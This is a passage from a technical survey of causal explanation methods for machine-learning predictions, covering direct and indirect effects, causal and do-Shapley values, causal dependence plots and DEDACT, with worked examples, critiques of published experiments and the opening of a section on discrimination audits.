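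A smaller error is that the expected prediction with only X1's direct arrow fixed is printed as 5/4 instead of 7/6. In that case, the model outputs the larger of 1 and the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The sum exceeds 1 by an average of ∫₀¹ t(1 − t) dt = 1/6 (counting sums below 1 as zero excess), so the expected prediction is 1 + 1/6 = 7/6. Correcting this changes how X1's score is divided between its two arrows, but not the score itself.

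### DAG-SHAP's experiments

Sun and colleagues compared DAG-SHAP with four feature-based methods on three datasets. In the simulated dataset, X1 and X2 are random numbers between 0 and 10, X3 and X4 are each the sum of X1, X2 and another random number, and the outcome is X1·X3 + X2·X4. The second dataset contains US census records on income. The third contains US labor-market data, and the model for it predicts wages from IQ, education and years in the current workplace.

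To get a benchmark, they split each feature that has several outgoing arrows into copies with one arrow each. In the simulated data, X1 becomes three copies, one for its direct effect on the outcome and one each for its effects on X3 and X4. They then calculated asymmetric causal Shapley values for the copies and added them up. The average distances from this benchmark, for neural networks, were:

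| | Simulated data | Census | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-SHAP | 6.84 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Marginal | 19.80 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Conditional | 31.02 | 0.61 | 2.44 |
| Causal | 58.75 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Asymmetric | 78.92 | 0.63 | 1.76 |

DAG-SHAP also came closest in all three datasets when the models consisted of decision trees. Part of its remaining distance is sampling error, since each estimate used only 200 orders. Sun and colleagues measured this error by repeating the estimates, and DAG-SHAP still came closest in every case after they subtracted it.

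The benchmark, however, is almost the same calculation as DAG-SHAP. Once each copy has a single outgoing arrow, fixing a copy amounts to fixing an arrow, and the rule that causes come before their effects allows the same orders. Sun and colleagues report that DAG-SHAP gives approximately the same totals on the split graph as on the original one. The small distances therefore confirm that the software implements the definition correctly, but they cannot show that the definition is better than the others, which measure different quantities. Marginal values, for example, measure direct effects, so they should differ from a benchmark that includes indirect ones.

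The speed test is more informative for someone who wants to use the method. Explaining one case with 100 features, 200 arrows and 128 sampled orders took 57.5 seconds on 128 processor threads, and two independent runs differed by about 5%.

The experiments leave out Shapley Flow and recursive Shapley values, on the grounds that every feature in these datasets has its own variation. Shapley Flow could have been included by adding noise variables, and it would have been the most useful comparison. In a linear model, its arrow scores agree with DAG-SHAP's on the direct and indirect effects of X1, so only data with interactions, such as the simulated outcome here, could show how much the two methods differ in practice.

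## Computing a direct effect separately

The methods described so far divide a prediction among features or arrows. Sarpong and Commey call this attribution and distinguish it from finding a causal feature effect, which is the change in a prediction when somebody intervenes on a feature. Anyone who can run the model and knows how its features cause one another can calculate these effects, which need not add up to a fixed total.

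### The procedure

To find the effects of one feature on one prediction:

1. Choose the feature and a reference value x* to compare with its actual value x.
2. Infer the noise of each mediator, which is the part of its recorded value that its causes do not explain.
3. Calculate the mediators' values at x* and at x with the same noise. Work in causal order, so that each mediator responds to the new values of its causes.
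4. Run the model on four rows: (x*, M(x*)), (x, M(x*)), (x*, M(x)) and (x, M(x)). Leave all other features at their recorded values.
5. Take the differences that define the total, natural direct and natural indirect effects, and note what remains of the total after subtracting the other two.

For X1 in the two-feature example, these steps give the direct effect of 1 and the indirect effect of 1.6 calculated earlier, with no remainder. In step 3, the mediators at x should match their recorded values, which is a check on step 2. For a categorical mediator, the analyst can average over several noise values, as in Shapley Flow.

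The population average takes slightly different steps:

1. Draw a row from the data and keep the features that the chosen feature does not affect.
2. Draw new noise for the mediators and use it to calculate their values at x* and at x.
3. Run the model on the same four combinations.
4. Repeat many times, average each of the four predictions, and take the differences.

Newly drawn noise is enough for an average effect because the average depends only on how the mediators are distributed at each value of the feature. Computing the effect for a single case requires that case's own noise, which is harder to find. The calculation takes only four model runs per case or draw, whereas the number of sets in the Shapley formula doubles with each added feature.

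It is better to calculate the indirect effect from its own pair of model runs than to subtract the direct effect from the total, because the remainder also includes any interaction. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) uses subtraction for the steps of an AI agent's run. It changes one step and keeps all later steps as they were in the actual run to get the direct effect, then subtracts this from the total to get the mediated effect. An earlier version of the paper reported that the two parts added up to the total to within 5.55 × 10⁻¹⁷. The current version withdraws that number and compares its estimates with hand calculations instead, because parts obtained by subtraction always add up to the total, so the match tested only the computer's arithmetic.

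### How the reference value changes the answer

In a linear model, the effects grow in proportion to the distance from the reference value. If the reference value of X1 is −1 instead of 0, its direct effect on the prediction doubles to 2 and its indirect effect doubles to 3.2.

When inputs interact, the reference value can matter much more. In the AND example, moving X1 from a reference value of 0 to 1 has no direct or indirect effect, because neither input can switch the output on alone, so the whole change of 1 is interaction. If the reference is instead the recorded value of 1 and X1 moves to 0, either input can switch the output off alone. The direct effect is then f(0, 1) − f(1, 1) = −1, and the indirect effect is f(1, 0) − f(1, 1) = −1. The total is also −1, so the interaction is +1.

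When the recorded value is the reference, the data already contain the mediators' values at that reference. The analyst can therefore find the natural direct effect by editing one field, without a causal model, but still needs one to find the indirect effect.

The right reference depends on the question. An applicant who wants a different decision would use their own recorded values as the reference. A planner who wants to know how many rentals summer adds compared with winter would use winter.

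### Causal dependence plots

A plot can show the effects for many values of a feature at once. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, draw three curves for each case. Let t be the value on the horizontal axis, x and m the recorded values of the feature and its mediators, and M(t) the mediators' values if somebody set the feature to t:

- Total curve: f(t, M(t))
- Natural direct curve: f(t, m)
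- Natural indirect curve: f(x, M(t))

The plot shows the individual curves as thin lines and their average as a thick one. In the two-feature example, the total curve for our case is 1 + 2.6t, the direct curve is 2.6 + t and the indirect curve is 2 + 1.6t. Their slopes are the total, direct and indirect effects per unit, and all three curves meet at t = 1, where they equal the actual prediction of 3.6.

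A partial dependence plot is a common way to show how a model responds to one feature. It also changes one field in every row, leaves the others alone and averages the predictions. Loftus and colleagues prove that it equals the average natural direct curve. It therefore omits indirect effects, as marginal Shapley values do.

The average direct curve is easy to misread as a natural direct effect. In the AND data, half of all cases are (0, 0), where the direct curve stays flat, and half are (1, 1), where it rises from 0 to 1. The average therefore rises by ½, although the natural direct effect of moving X1 from 0 to 1 is zero. Each case's curve measures a natural direct effect only for changes that start at that case's recorded value. For changes that start elsewhere, it measures a controlled direct effect with the mediators held at their recorded values. Showing the individual curves, as Loftus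 and colleagues recommend, makes the two groups visible.

Their main example is a simulation of graduates' starting salaries. Parental income P affects school funding F, and both affect the salary S:

F = 2P³ + noise
S = F − P² + noise

Moving P from 0.5 to 1 raises the salary by 1 on average, which is the sum of a direct effect of −0.75 and an indirect effect of 1.75 through school funding. Anyone who looked only at this formula's direct curve would conclude that higher parental income lowers salaries.

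The plots for models trained on these data describe the models, which can differ from the formula. A random forest's direct curve rose with parental income, although the true direct curve falls. Its partial dependence plot suggested only a weak dependence on income, while its total curve rose more steeply and was closer to the truth. A linear model's total curve was non-linear because school funding depends non-linearly on income.

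The published version also applies the method to the random forest's errors. Loftus and colleagues found no trend when they plotted the errors against parental income in the usual way, but a trend appeared when they changed income and let school funding change in response. The forest had fitted the data well with the wrong formula, and they could not have detected this from its accuracy on ordinary data.

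The two kinds of curve can also slope in opposite directions on real data. Loftus and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the level of one protein in human cells from the levels of others. Raising the protein PKA increased the prediction when the proteins it affects could respond, but decreased it when they were held fixed. SHAP values also showed a decrease. A reader could therefore draw opposite conclusions from two correct plots. Both plots describe the network, so they don't show what would happen in real cells.

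The plots can also include a variable that is not an input to the model, if the causal model links it to the inputs. For example, an analyst could plot predicted lung cancer risk against a gene that affects smoking.

### Counterfactual Shapley values

Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, start from the actual case and reset features to reference values, keeping the case's own noise. Their natural total effect of a set of features Z is the actual prediction minus the prediction after resetting Z and letting all other features respond as they normally would. The reference values come from another case drawn at random, and the results are averages over many draws.

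The generalized direct effect of a feature X is the additional effect of resetting X after resetting the features in Z:

GDE_Z(X) = NTE(Z ∪ {X}) − NTE(Z)

where NTE stands for the natural total effect. Despite its name, the GDE can include indirect effects, because any mediators outside Z respond when X changes. For X1 in the two-feature example, with reference values of 0:

| Features already reset | Prediction before resetting X1 | Prediction after | GDE of X1 |
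|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 1 | 2.6 |
| X2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first result is X1's total effect, and the second equals its direct effect. The second row's calculation still differs from that of a natural direct effect. The GDE sets X2 to 0, its value in the reference case, while the natural direct effect sets X2 to 0.5, the value it would have had in this case if X1 had been 0. The two calculations give the same result here only because the model is linear.

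A counterfactual Shapley value averages the GDE over all orders of resetting the features. For X1, this gives ½ × 2.6 + ½ × 1 = 1.8, and X2 has the same value. These are also their causal Shapley values, so counterfactual Shapley values do not separate direct from indirect effects either.

In the AND example, with a reference value of 0, the causal Shapley values are 1 for X1 and 0 for X2. The counterfactual Shapley values are ½ for each input, because they start from the actual case, where resetting either input alone turns the output off.

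Random reference values also give more credit to unusual causes. Lee and colleagues give the example of a fire that requires both lightning and oxygen. If lightning is present 1% of the time and oxygen 99% of the time, the formula gives lightning a score of about 0.985 and oxygen about 0.005. If the reference were fixed at the absence of both, each would score ½. Lee and colleagues consider the unequal scores better because people prefer to explain events by their abnormal causes.

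Counterfactual Shapley values still divide responsibility equally between Alice's gender and her credit score, even though the bank rejected her without checking the score. This is because resetting either one alone leaves her rejected. Urbaniak and colleagues' own method averages over different choices of which variables to hold at their actual values. It ranked her credit above her gender when they held no variables, but put her gender first when they held some.

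### Colored digits and smiling faces

Lee and colleagues compared their scores with conditional and causal Shapley values in two image experiments. The first used colored handwritten digits whose hue was strongly correlated with the digit. Lower digits were paler, and zeros were entirely white. One classifier learned from the color images and another from grayscale copies, so the second could not use hue. The correct score for hue was therefore zero for the grayscale classifier and for white digits in the color classifier.

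| Scores | Grayscale classifier | Color classifier, white zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | not zero, the same as for the color classifier | not zero |
| Causal | zero | not zero |
| Counterfactual | zero | bounds that include zero |

Causal Shapley values assigned credit to hue on white digits because they average over all cases, most of which have color. The counterfactual method uses the fact that this digit is white. But Lee and colleagues could calculate only upper and lower bounds for their scores, so the last cell is weaker evidence than an estimate of zero would be.

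The second experiment used photographs of celebrities and classifiers that predict whether a person's mouth is open. Smiling often opens the mouth, so a standard classifier may rely on the smile. Lee and colleagues trained a second classifier on data reweighted to make smiling and an open mouth independent. They expected smiling to have no effect on this classifier's prediction for a person who smiles with a closed mouth.

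In one such photograph, conditional and causal Shapley values gave smiling a positive score for both classifiers. The counterfactual score for smiling was positive for the standard classifier and indistinguishable from zero for the reweighted one. The same test covered 20 photographs for each combination of smiling and mouth position. When only one of the two was present, the signs of the counterfactual scores differed significantly between the classifiers (p < 0.001), while the other scores generally did not distinguish them.

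The digit experiment is the better test because converting images to grayscale removes hue completely. In the face experiment, the expected zero depends on the assumptions that smiling never closes a mouth and that reweighting stopped the classifier from using the smile. Neither experiment compares the scores with separately calculated direct and indirect effects.

### Direct use and associated information in DEDACT

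Feature importance can also describe a whole model instead of a single prediction. A common measure, permutation importance, is the increase in the model's errors when one column of the data is shuffled. It shows how much the model relies on the column directly, but not where the column's information comes from.

König, Freiesleben and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)*, split importance in two ways. "DI from" measures how much of a feature's direct importance another variable's information can explain. "AI via" measures how much of a variable's information about the outcome enters the model through a particular feature. In the bicycle model, for example, all the season's information enters through temperature.

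For "DI from", the method rebuilds a feature from another variable instead of shuffling it. Suppose the outcome in the two-feature example is exactly x1 + 2·x2, so the model makes no errors. Shuffling X2 raises the average squared error to 8. Replacing each value of X2 with one drawn from cases with the same X1 raises it to only 2.88. Information from X1 therefore explains 5.12 of the 8, or 64%.

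The same calculation in the other direction gives the same percentage. Shuffling X1 raises the error to 2, and rebuilding X1 from X2 reduces the error to 0.72, so X2 explains 64% of X1's importance even though X2 does not affect X1. DEDACT does not need a causal graph, but because it does not use one, its components are not indirect effects.

This matters for interpreting the first simulation by König and colleagues, which concerns prostate cancer. The diagnoses in the training data wrongly depend on PSA, a substance measured in the blood. The model's only inputs are a biomarker and how much a patient cycles, and it learns to use cycling as a stand-in for PSA. DEDACT showed that information about PSA leaked in through cycling and accounted for all of cycling's importance, which suggests removing that feature. But PSA has no effect on the model's prediction, because cycling raises PSA levels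 and not the reverse, so changing a patient's PSA level would leave the prediction the same.

In the second simulation, age, sex and race affected income partly through features such as occupation and education. DEDACT correctly identified which features carried the information from each of the three.

König and colleagues offer a fast version of the method that can count shared information more than once, and a slower version that uses Shapley values to make the components add up. Both simulations used linear relationships and Gaussian noise, which make the conditional distributions easy to estimate. The method also combines separately drawn features in one row, so it can run the model on impossible inputs.

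### Indirect effects in neural networks

An ordinary neural network has no connections between its inputs, so changing one input cannot change another. Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, add these connections according to a causal graph. Each training round first trains the usual part of the network on recorded inputs. It then replaces every feature that has known causes with a prediction from those causes, and trains the whole network with a penalty for predictions that differ from the recorded values. After training, the added connections supply the mediators' values for the procedure above.

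They compared the resulting total effects with the true ones. The average errors were:

| | Simulated data | Car fuel economy | Lung cancer | Proteins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with connected inputs | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| Causal Shapley values | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 1.05 |

Causal Shapley values include only part of each indirect effect, so they were bound to do badly here. The difference on the lung cancer data is also far smaller than the variation between runs. Training the same network without the added connections gives a fairer comparison, and on the simulated data this raised the error from 0.06 to 0.08. The results support the method for total effects, but it requires training a new network and cannot explain one that is already in use.

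*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) adds the causal links to the explanation instead. Integrated Gradients moves all inputs gradually from a baseline to their actual values and credits each input with the changes in the prediction that its own movement causes, so it captures only direct effects. The causal version lets one input's movement depend on another input and separates the contributions with the chain rule from calculus.

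On a straight path from 0 in the two-feature example, X1 gets a direct part of 1 and an indirect part of 1.6. X2 gets only 1 instead of its full direct effect of 2.6, because the parts must add up to 3.6. The direct and indirect parts also include interactions without showing them separately. For example, if X2 copies X1 in the model x1·x2, which matches AND when the inputs are 0 or 1, X1 gets a direct part of ½ and an indirect part of ½.

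Causal links between features can also change which features count as causes. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant whom a network classifies as high risk. When the calculation includes these links, the lack of a high income is a sufficient cause on its own, because a higher income would also have changed other features. When it treats the features as independent, the smallest causes are pairs, such as income together with high expenses.

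The same approach works for models that produce images. To compute the direct effect, *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) changes one attribute of an image and keeps the mediators at their observed values. For the indirect effect, it keeps the attribute fixed and updates the mediators. Each effect is the difference between two images, which the paper uses for qualitative checks on a model rather than as a score.

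### What a report to a user should contain

A report should first state the reference value, since every effect depends on it. It should then give the direct effect, the indirect effect through each mediator and any remaining interaction, along with the causal graph used to compute them.

To divide an indirect effect among several mediators, an analyst can keep the feature at its reference value and move the mediators one at a time, in causal order, to the values they take at the feature's actual value. The change in the prediction at each move is that mediator's share of the indirect effect. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) gives this formula for population averages, and *Sequential Transport for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026) uses the same idea for individual cases. In the second paper's data on reoffending, prior offenses and the degree of the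 charge contributed most to the indirect effect of race, while age contributed less.

These contributions add up to the natural indirect effect, but one mediator's contribution can include effects that pass through another. If season affects temperature and temperature affects humidity, the effect that passes through both counts towards humidity, because humidity is the last feature before the model. When mediators interact, the contributions also depend on the order in which the mediators are changed. If a model outputs 1 only when two mediators are both 1, whichever is changed last gets all the credit. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) uses a different kind of indirect effect, which needs no assumption about the causal order of the mediators.

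For the examples used here, the entries would be:

| | X1 in the two-feature example | X2 in the two-feature example | X1 in the AND example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference value → actual value | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1.3 | 0 → 1 |
| Direct effect | 1 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Indirect effect through X2 | 1.6 | none | 0 |
| Interaction left over | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total effect | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1 |

For the AND example, the report should also explain in words that the output rises only because X1 and X2 change together. Without that explanation, a user would see two zeros and might conclude that X1 does not matter.

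## What must be known about how features cause one another

In the two-feature example, anyone who can run the model can find out that X1 has a direct effect of 1. Its indirect effect of 1.6 also depends on the assumption that X1 causes X2, and some other effects require even more than the direction of the arrows. For a trained model f whose inputs are all on record, the requirements are:

| Quantity | What it requires |
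|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | the model |
| Marginal Shapley value | the model and a sample of rows |
| Average natural direct effect | the model, and the distribution of the other inputs if someone sets the feature to its reference value |
| Average total effect and average natural indirect effect | the same, plus the distribution of the other inputs if someone sets the feature to its new value |
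| Total and natural effects for a single case | the model, the equations that link the features, and the case's own noise |
| Some path-specific effects | the model, and how a mediator's values at the two settings of the feature go together in the same case |

The single-case row has one exception: as noted earlier, a natural direct effect measured from the recorded value requires only the model.

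### Natural effects on patients and on models

For a real outcome, the average natural direct effect depends on an assumption that no ordinary experiment can test. In Pearl's drug example, suppose that nobody recovers without the drug. On the drug, half of the patients recover only if they take aspirin, and the other half only if they don't. Half of all patients take aspirin without the drug. Half also take it on the drug, but then whether they take it is unrelated to whether it helps them.

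To find the natural direct effect, we give everyone the drug together with the aspirin they would have taken without it. The result depends on who those aspirin takers are:

| Who takes aspirin without the drug | Share who recover | Natural direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the patients who need aspirin on the drug | all | 1 |
| A random half | half | ½ |
| Exactly the patients who must avoid aspirin on the drug | none | 0 |

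Every trial that puts each patient in a single condition has the same results in all three situations. Half of the patients on the drug recover, whether they decide for themselves about taking aspirin or a doctor decides for them, and nobody recovers without the drug.

Researchers usually assume what Steen and Vansteelandt call cross-world independence, which means that a patient's response to the new treatment at a given level of the mediator is unrelated to the mediator value the patient would have had under the old treatment. In this example, the assumption gives ½. It is more plausible within groups of similar patients, so researchers in the job-search trial had to adjust for pre-workshop depression, because it probably affected both finding work and later depression. Adjusting for confidence in the same way would not work, because the workshops change it.

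A model that reads only the drug and the aspirin would predict a 50% chance of recovery for every patient on the drug. Its natural direct effect is ½ in all three situations, with no assumption about who takes aspirin. The reason is visible in the term that causes the trouble:

E[Y(x, M(x*))] = Σ_m E[ Y(x, m) | M(x*) = m ] · P(M(x*) = m)

The expectation on the right combines a patient's outcome in one world with the same patient's mediator in another. If the outcome is the output of a fixed model without hidden noise, this expectation is simply f(x, m), the same number for every case with those inputs. Let V stand for all inputs other than the feature, and V(x*) for the values they take if someone sets the feature to x*. Then

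average natural direct effect = E[f(x, V(x*))] − E[f(x*, V(x*))]

Both terms use the distribution of V under the same single intervention. Loftus and colleagues make the same simplification when they add the model's output to the causal graph as a variable and set its noise to zero.

In the bicycle data, the direct effect of the season is easy to calculate if no other feature causes the season and no hidden cause links it to the other features. The analyst takes the recorded winter days, changes the season field to "summer", keeps the winter temperatures and averages the change in the prediction. The same method would be wrong for temperature. Days at 13 degrees come mostly from certain seasons, but setting the temperature does not change the season, so the analyst has to draw the seasons from the whole year.

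The average indirect effect, E[f(x*, V(x))] − E[f(x*, V(x*))], depends on the distribution of V(x) and the distribution of V(x*). The analyst can estimate the two separately, because it doesn't matter which value of V(x) goes with which value of V(x*).

Pearl shows that if all noise terms are independent, the same formula gives the natural direct effect on the real outcome when f is replaced by the average outcome at each combination of inputs. Therefore, if a model has learned these averages perfectly and cross-world independence holds, the natural direct effect on its output equals the natural direct effect on the real outcome.

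### Where the simplification fails

V must include every input to the model. If a lending model also uses a loan officer's rating that is missing from the analyst's data, two applicants with the same recorded inputs can get different predictions. The rating may also be related to the mediators, which would bring back the problem with the aspirin takers. Random numbers that a model draws independently of its inputs don't cause this problem, because the analyst can average over them.

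The formula gives only an average. Even the results of every possible experiment on the features may not determine the indirect effect for a single case. In the two-feature example, suppose the noise is subtracted instead of added when X1 is above ½, so that X2 = 0.8·X1 − U there. The noise is symmetric around 0, so the data and the results of every experiment stay the same. But for the case with x1 = 1 and x2 = 1.3, U is now −0.5 instead of 0.5, and X2 would have been −0.5 if X1 had been 0. The indirect effect for this case rises from 1.6 to 3.6, while the average over all cases is still 1.6. Shapley Flow infers the noise in numerical features by subtracting a predicted value from the recorded one, which assumes that noise enters in the same way at every value of X1.

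Path-specific effects can cause the same problem for averages. Suppose that season affects temperature, temperature affects humidity, and the model outputs 1 only if both temperature and humidity are high. Humidity copies temperature, and half of all days are warm in either season. To isolate the route season → temperature → humidity → prediction, we give the model the winter temperature together with the humidity that the summer temperature would produce. The output is 1 only for days that would be warm in both seasons:

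| Days that are warm in winter | Average output | Path-specific effect |
|---|---|---|
| would also be warm in summer | ½ | 0 |
| are warm in summer half of the time | ¼ | −¼ |
| would be cool in summer | 0 | −½ |

The data are the same in all three rows. Pearl points out that data cannot in general determine an effect along this kind of route, even without hidden common causes. The problem would disappear if the model added a function of temperature to a function of humidity, because the analyst could average the two parts separately. It also doesn't arise for the natural direct effect of season, because temperature and humidity then both keep their winter values.

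### What a wrong graph changes

The requirements so far assume that the analyst has the right graph. In the two-feature example, the data fit all three of the causal structures compared earlier, but the indirect effect of X1 differs between them:

| Causal structure | Direct effect of X1 | Indirect effect of X1 | Causal Shapley values of X1 and X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 causes X2 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.8 and 1.8 |
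| X2 causes X1 | 1 | 0 | 0.48 and 3.12 |
| A hidden variable causes both | 1 | 0 | 1 and 2.6 |

An analyst who reverses the causal arrow therefore either reports a nonexistent indirect effect of 1.6 or misses a real one, and more data would not reveal the mistake.

The uncertainty is even greater if X1 may cause X2 and a hidden variable may also affect both. Let a be the change in X2 caused by a one-unit increase in X1. For any value of a, some hidden variable could make the correlation 0.8, so the indirect effect, 2a, could be any number. If a = −1, for example, raising X1 by one unit would lower the prediction by 2 through X2, even though the two features rise together in the data.

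When inputs interact, the wrong graph can also change the natural direct effect. If X2 copies X1 in the AND example, moving X1 from 0 to 1 has an average natural direct effect of 0, because X2 is held at 0. If a hidden variable sets both inputs, X2 is 1 in half of the cases regardless of how X1 is changed, and the effect is ½. Only the controlled direct effects are unaffected by errors in the graph.

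In tests on simulated gene data, *Causal Integrated Gradients* performed about as well with a flawed graph as with a perfect one when the errors were extra arrows or involved only genes without a causal role. When the analyst fits the equations, an extra arrow gets a strength near zero, as long as the feature's true causes are also in the equation. Fitting cannot restore a missing arrow or correct a reversed one.

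*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) found that scores on US census data changed when a detailed graph with 26 arrows replaced a coarse ordering of groups of features. It argues that scores should respond when a change to the graph substantially alters which features can come before others. An analyst who is unsure of an arrow can calculate the effects with and without it and report both. Causal Shapley values accept a partial causal order, so the analyst doesn't have to specify every arrow, but the order of the groups is still an assumption.

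### The prediction and the real outcome

A graph of the features is enough to explain a prediction f(X). To explain the real outcome Y, the analyst also has to know how Y fits into the graph. The difference is large when a feature is an effect of Y, as in the diabetes simulation by Martin and Haufe, where breakfast and diabetes both raise a patient's glucose reading:

| | Effect on whether the patient has diabetes | Effect on a perfect model's prediction |
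|---|---|---|
| Raising glucose | none | positive |
| Eating a larger breakfast | none | negative directly, positive through glucose, zero in total |

The two effects of breakfast on the prediction cancel because a perfect model subtracts exactly what breakfast adds to the reading. A developer checking the model needs the right-hand column, but a doctor who wants to prevent diabetes needs the left-hand one and could do harm by using the right-hand one instead.

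### do-Shapley values

Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, extend causal Shapley values to real outcomes. Their example is the subscription company from the article on SHAP's website, which wants to know what keeps its customers. Nobody can run the customer's decision on chosen inputs as one can run a model, so the company has to infer the effects from its records. The value function is

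v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]

and the resulting scores are called do-Shapley values. If Y is the output of a model, they are the same as causal Shapley values.

Jung and colleagues prove that these are the only scores that satisfy four conditions. Three are the efficiency, null player and symmetry properties, applied to the effects of interventions. The fourth requires the scores of any group of features to approximate the effect of setting that group, as closely as a weighted least-squares fit allows. The usual uniqueness theorem for Shapley values takes the value function v as given, whereas this one also singles out the causal one.

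Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) write in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* that the do-Shapley value "strictly isolates the total causal effect" of an intervention on a feature. The two-feature example contradicts this, because if Y is x1 + 2·x2 plus independent noise, X1 has a total effect of 2.6 but a do-Shapley value of 1.8.

The scores can be estimated from records only if the graph and the distribution of the data together determine v(S) for every set S. Statisticians call such scores identifiable. Jung and colleagues give a sufficient condition that software can check quickly: no feature may be linked to a feature it directly affects by a shared hidden cause or a chain of them. Witter and colleagues prove that the scores are identifiable if and only if the effect of setting each feature on its own is identifiable, so 20 features require 20 checks instead of about a million.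 In the two-feature example with both an arrow and a hidden cause, the effect of setting X1 is not identifiable.

Jung and colleagues propose three ways to estimate v(S):

- Weighting gives more weight to recorded cases whose feature values were unlikely given their causes, so that the weighted data resemble an experiment.
- Regression predicts the outcome from the features and averages the predictions over the unfixed features.
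- Double machine learning combines the two and still converges on the right answer if one of them uses a wrong model.

In tests on simulated data with three features and 100 to 1,000 cases, all three estimators did about equally well when their models were right. The combined estimator did best when errors were added to the fitted models, and it also converged when either of its two parts was wrong. The theory assumes discrete features, and the general estimators cover only graphs without hidden common causes and graphs in which the features do not affect one another.

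### One learned causal model for all the sets

With these estimators, each v(S) may need its own formula and fitted models. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* proposes training a single causal model instead. The analyst supplies the graph, and the software fits an equation with a noise term to each feature, adjusting the equations until simulated data match the real data. To estimate v(S), it fixes the features in S, simulates the others and averages the outcome.

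If v(S) is identifiable, a learned causal model with the right graph and the right distribution of data gives the correct v(S), even if its equations differ from the real ones. Its effects for a single case may still be wrong, as the example with the reversed noise shows.

The same paper shows how to score the noise in a real outcome. The do-Shapley values of the features add up to the expected outcome minus the average, which leaves out whatever was unusual about this case. If the noise is simply added to the outcome and no hidden variable affects both the outcome and a feature, the noise gets its own score, equal to the actual outcome minus the expected outcome. With an expected outcome of 3.6 and an actual outcome of 4, the noise scores 0.4.

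On 30 simulated datasets, the learned models that matched the data better also gave more accurate scores, and a simple linear model did worst. The researchers gave every model the correct graph, so the test does not show how accurate the scores are when the graph is wrong. They acknowledge that the method is sensitive to errors in the graph and lacks protection comparable to what double machine learning offers.

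The methods in both papers save time by identifying sets that must have the same value. In the earlier chain of ten features, where each copies the one before and the model reads only the last, fixing the third feature makes it irrelevant whether the first two are fixed. The 1,024 sets therefore have at most 11 different values of v(S). The 2025 paper's method detects such repeats as they occur, which cut the time to explain one case with 100 features and 1,000 sampled orders from 26 minutes to 21. Witter and colleagues list the distinct groups of sets directly. If there is time to evaluate every group, their scores are exact up to rounding. Otherwise, they estimate the scores from a sample of groups.

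Neither shortcut helps if the outcome depends directly on every feature, as it does for many trained models, because each fixed feature then matters regardless of which others are fixed. On 156 real datasets, Witter and colleagues often found far fewer groups than sets. They learned the graphs from the data and assumed they were correct, so their experiments test the calculation, not the causal claims.

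### Learning the graph from data

Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, address the missing graph by learning it from the data. Their method has four steps:

1. The PC algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes the link if the two are independent, or become independent once other variables are known. It then uses patterns such as colliders to find the direction of some of the remaining links.
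2. An algorithm called IDA estimates the strength of each arrow in every graph that fits the result, and Causal SHAP averages these estimates.
3. The method calculates causal Shapley values, with linear equations and Gaussian noise for features that have causes.
4. It multiplies each value by the size of that feature's total effect on the outcome, as a share of all such effects, and rescales the results so that they add up to the prediction minus the average.

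The two-feature example shows the limits of the first two steps. The PC algorithm cannot find the direction of a link between two correlated features from those features alone. The effect of X1 on X2 is 0.8 in one possible graph and 0 in the other. Averaging them gives 0.4, which is wrong in both graphs.

The fourth step causes problems even when the graph is right. X1 and X2 both have causal Shapley values of 1.8, and their total effects per unit are 2.6 and 2. Causal SHAP therefore gives them 2.03 and 1.57, which match neither their direct nor their total effects. The causal Shapley values already reflect the features' effects, so the multiplication counts those effects twice.

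The rescaling can reverse the signs of the scores. On a day with x1 = 0.5 and x2 = −0.3, the prediction is −0.1, and the causal Shapley values are 0.9 for X1 and −1 for X2. After the multiplication, the two scores add up to a positive number. To bring the sum back to −0.1, the method has to multiply both by a negative number, so X1 gets −0.69 and X2 gets 0.59.

Ng and colleagues first tested Causal SHAP on simulated data in which smoking and stress raise the risk of lung cancer and also lead people to drink more coffee. Coffee has no effect on the risk, and Causal SHAP gave it a score of exactly zero, while two common versions of SHAP gave it 1.82 and 1.95. Zero is correct for the real risk, but Causal SHAP gives zero to any feature without a causal path to the outcome, even if the model uses it. The other two scores suggest that this model did use coffee, which someone looking for errors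 in the model would want to know.

Causal SHAP gave smoking a score of 5.35, close to the benchmark of 5.22. In a second simulation, it gave sleep duration a score of 2.24, below the benchmark of 3.64. The benchmarks are ordinary SHAP scores computed with fewer features, so they are not independent measures of the causal effects.

On two medical datasets, Ng and colleagues added features to a model in order of importance and measured how well it then distinguished patients with and without the disease. Causal SHAP scored 0.8594 on irritable bowel syndrome and 0.6271 on colorectal cancer, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best competing methods scored 0.8589 and 0.6263. These gaps of less than 0.001 are far smaller than the variation between runs, about 0.02. A method can also score well on this test by ranking predictive features highly, whether or not they cause the disease.

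The PC algorithm, as used here, assumes that no hidden variables affect the data. Ng and colleagues plan to replace it with an algorithm that allows for hidden variables, and to combine the results from several possible graphs.

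## Direct use and proxies in discrimination audits

An auditor checking a hiring or lending model for discrimination may want to know whether the model uses a person's race or sex (a direct effect), or whether race or sex affects the decision through other inputs (an indirect effect). An auditor who measures the wrong effect can clear a model that disadvantages a group.

### The court's question

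In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corporation* (1996), the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit considered whether a steel company had fired a worker because of her race. The court said the central question is whether the employer would have done the same if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had remained the same".

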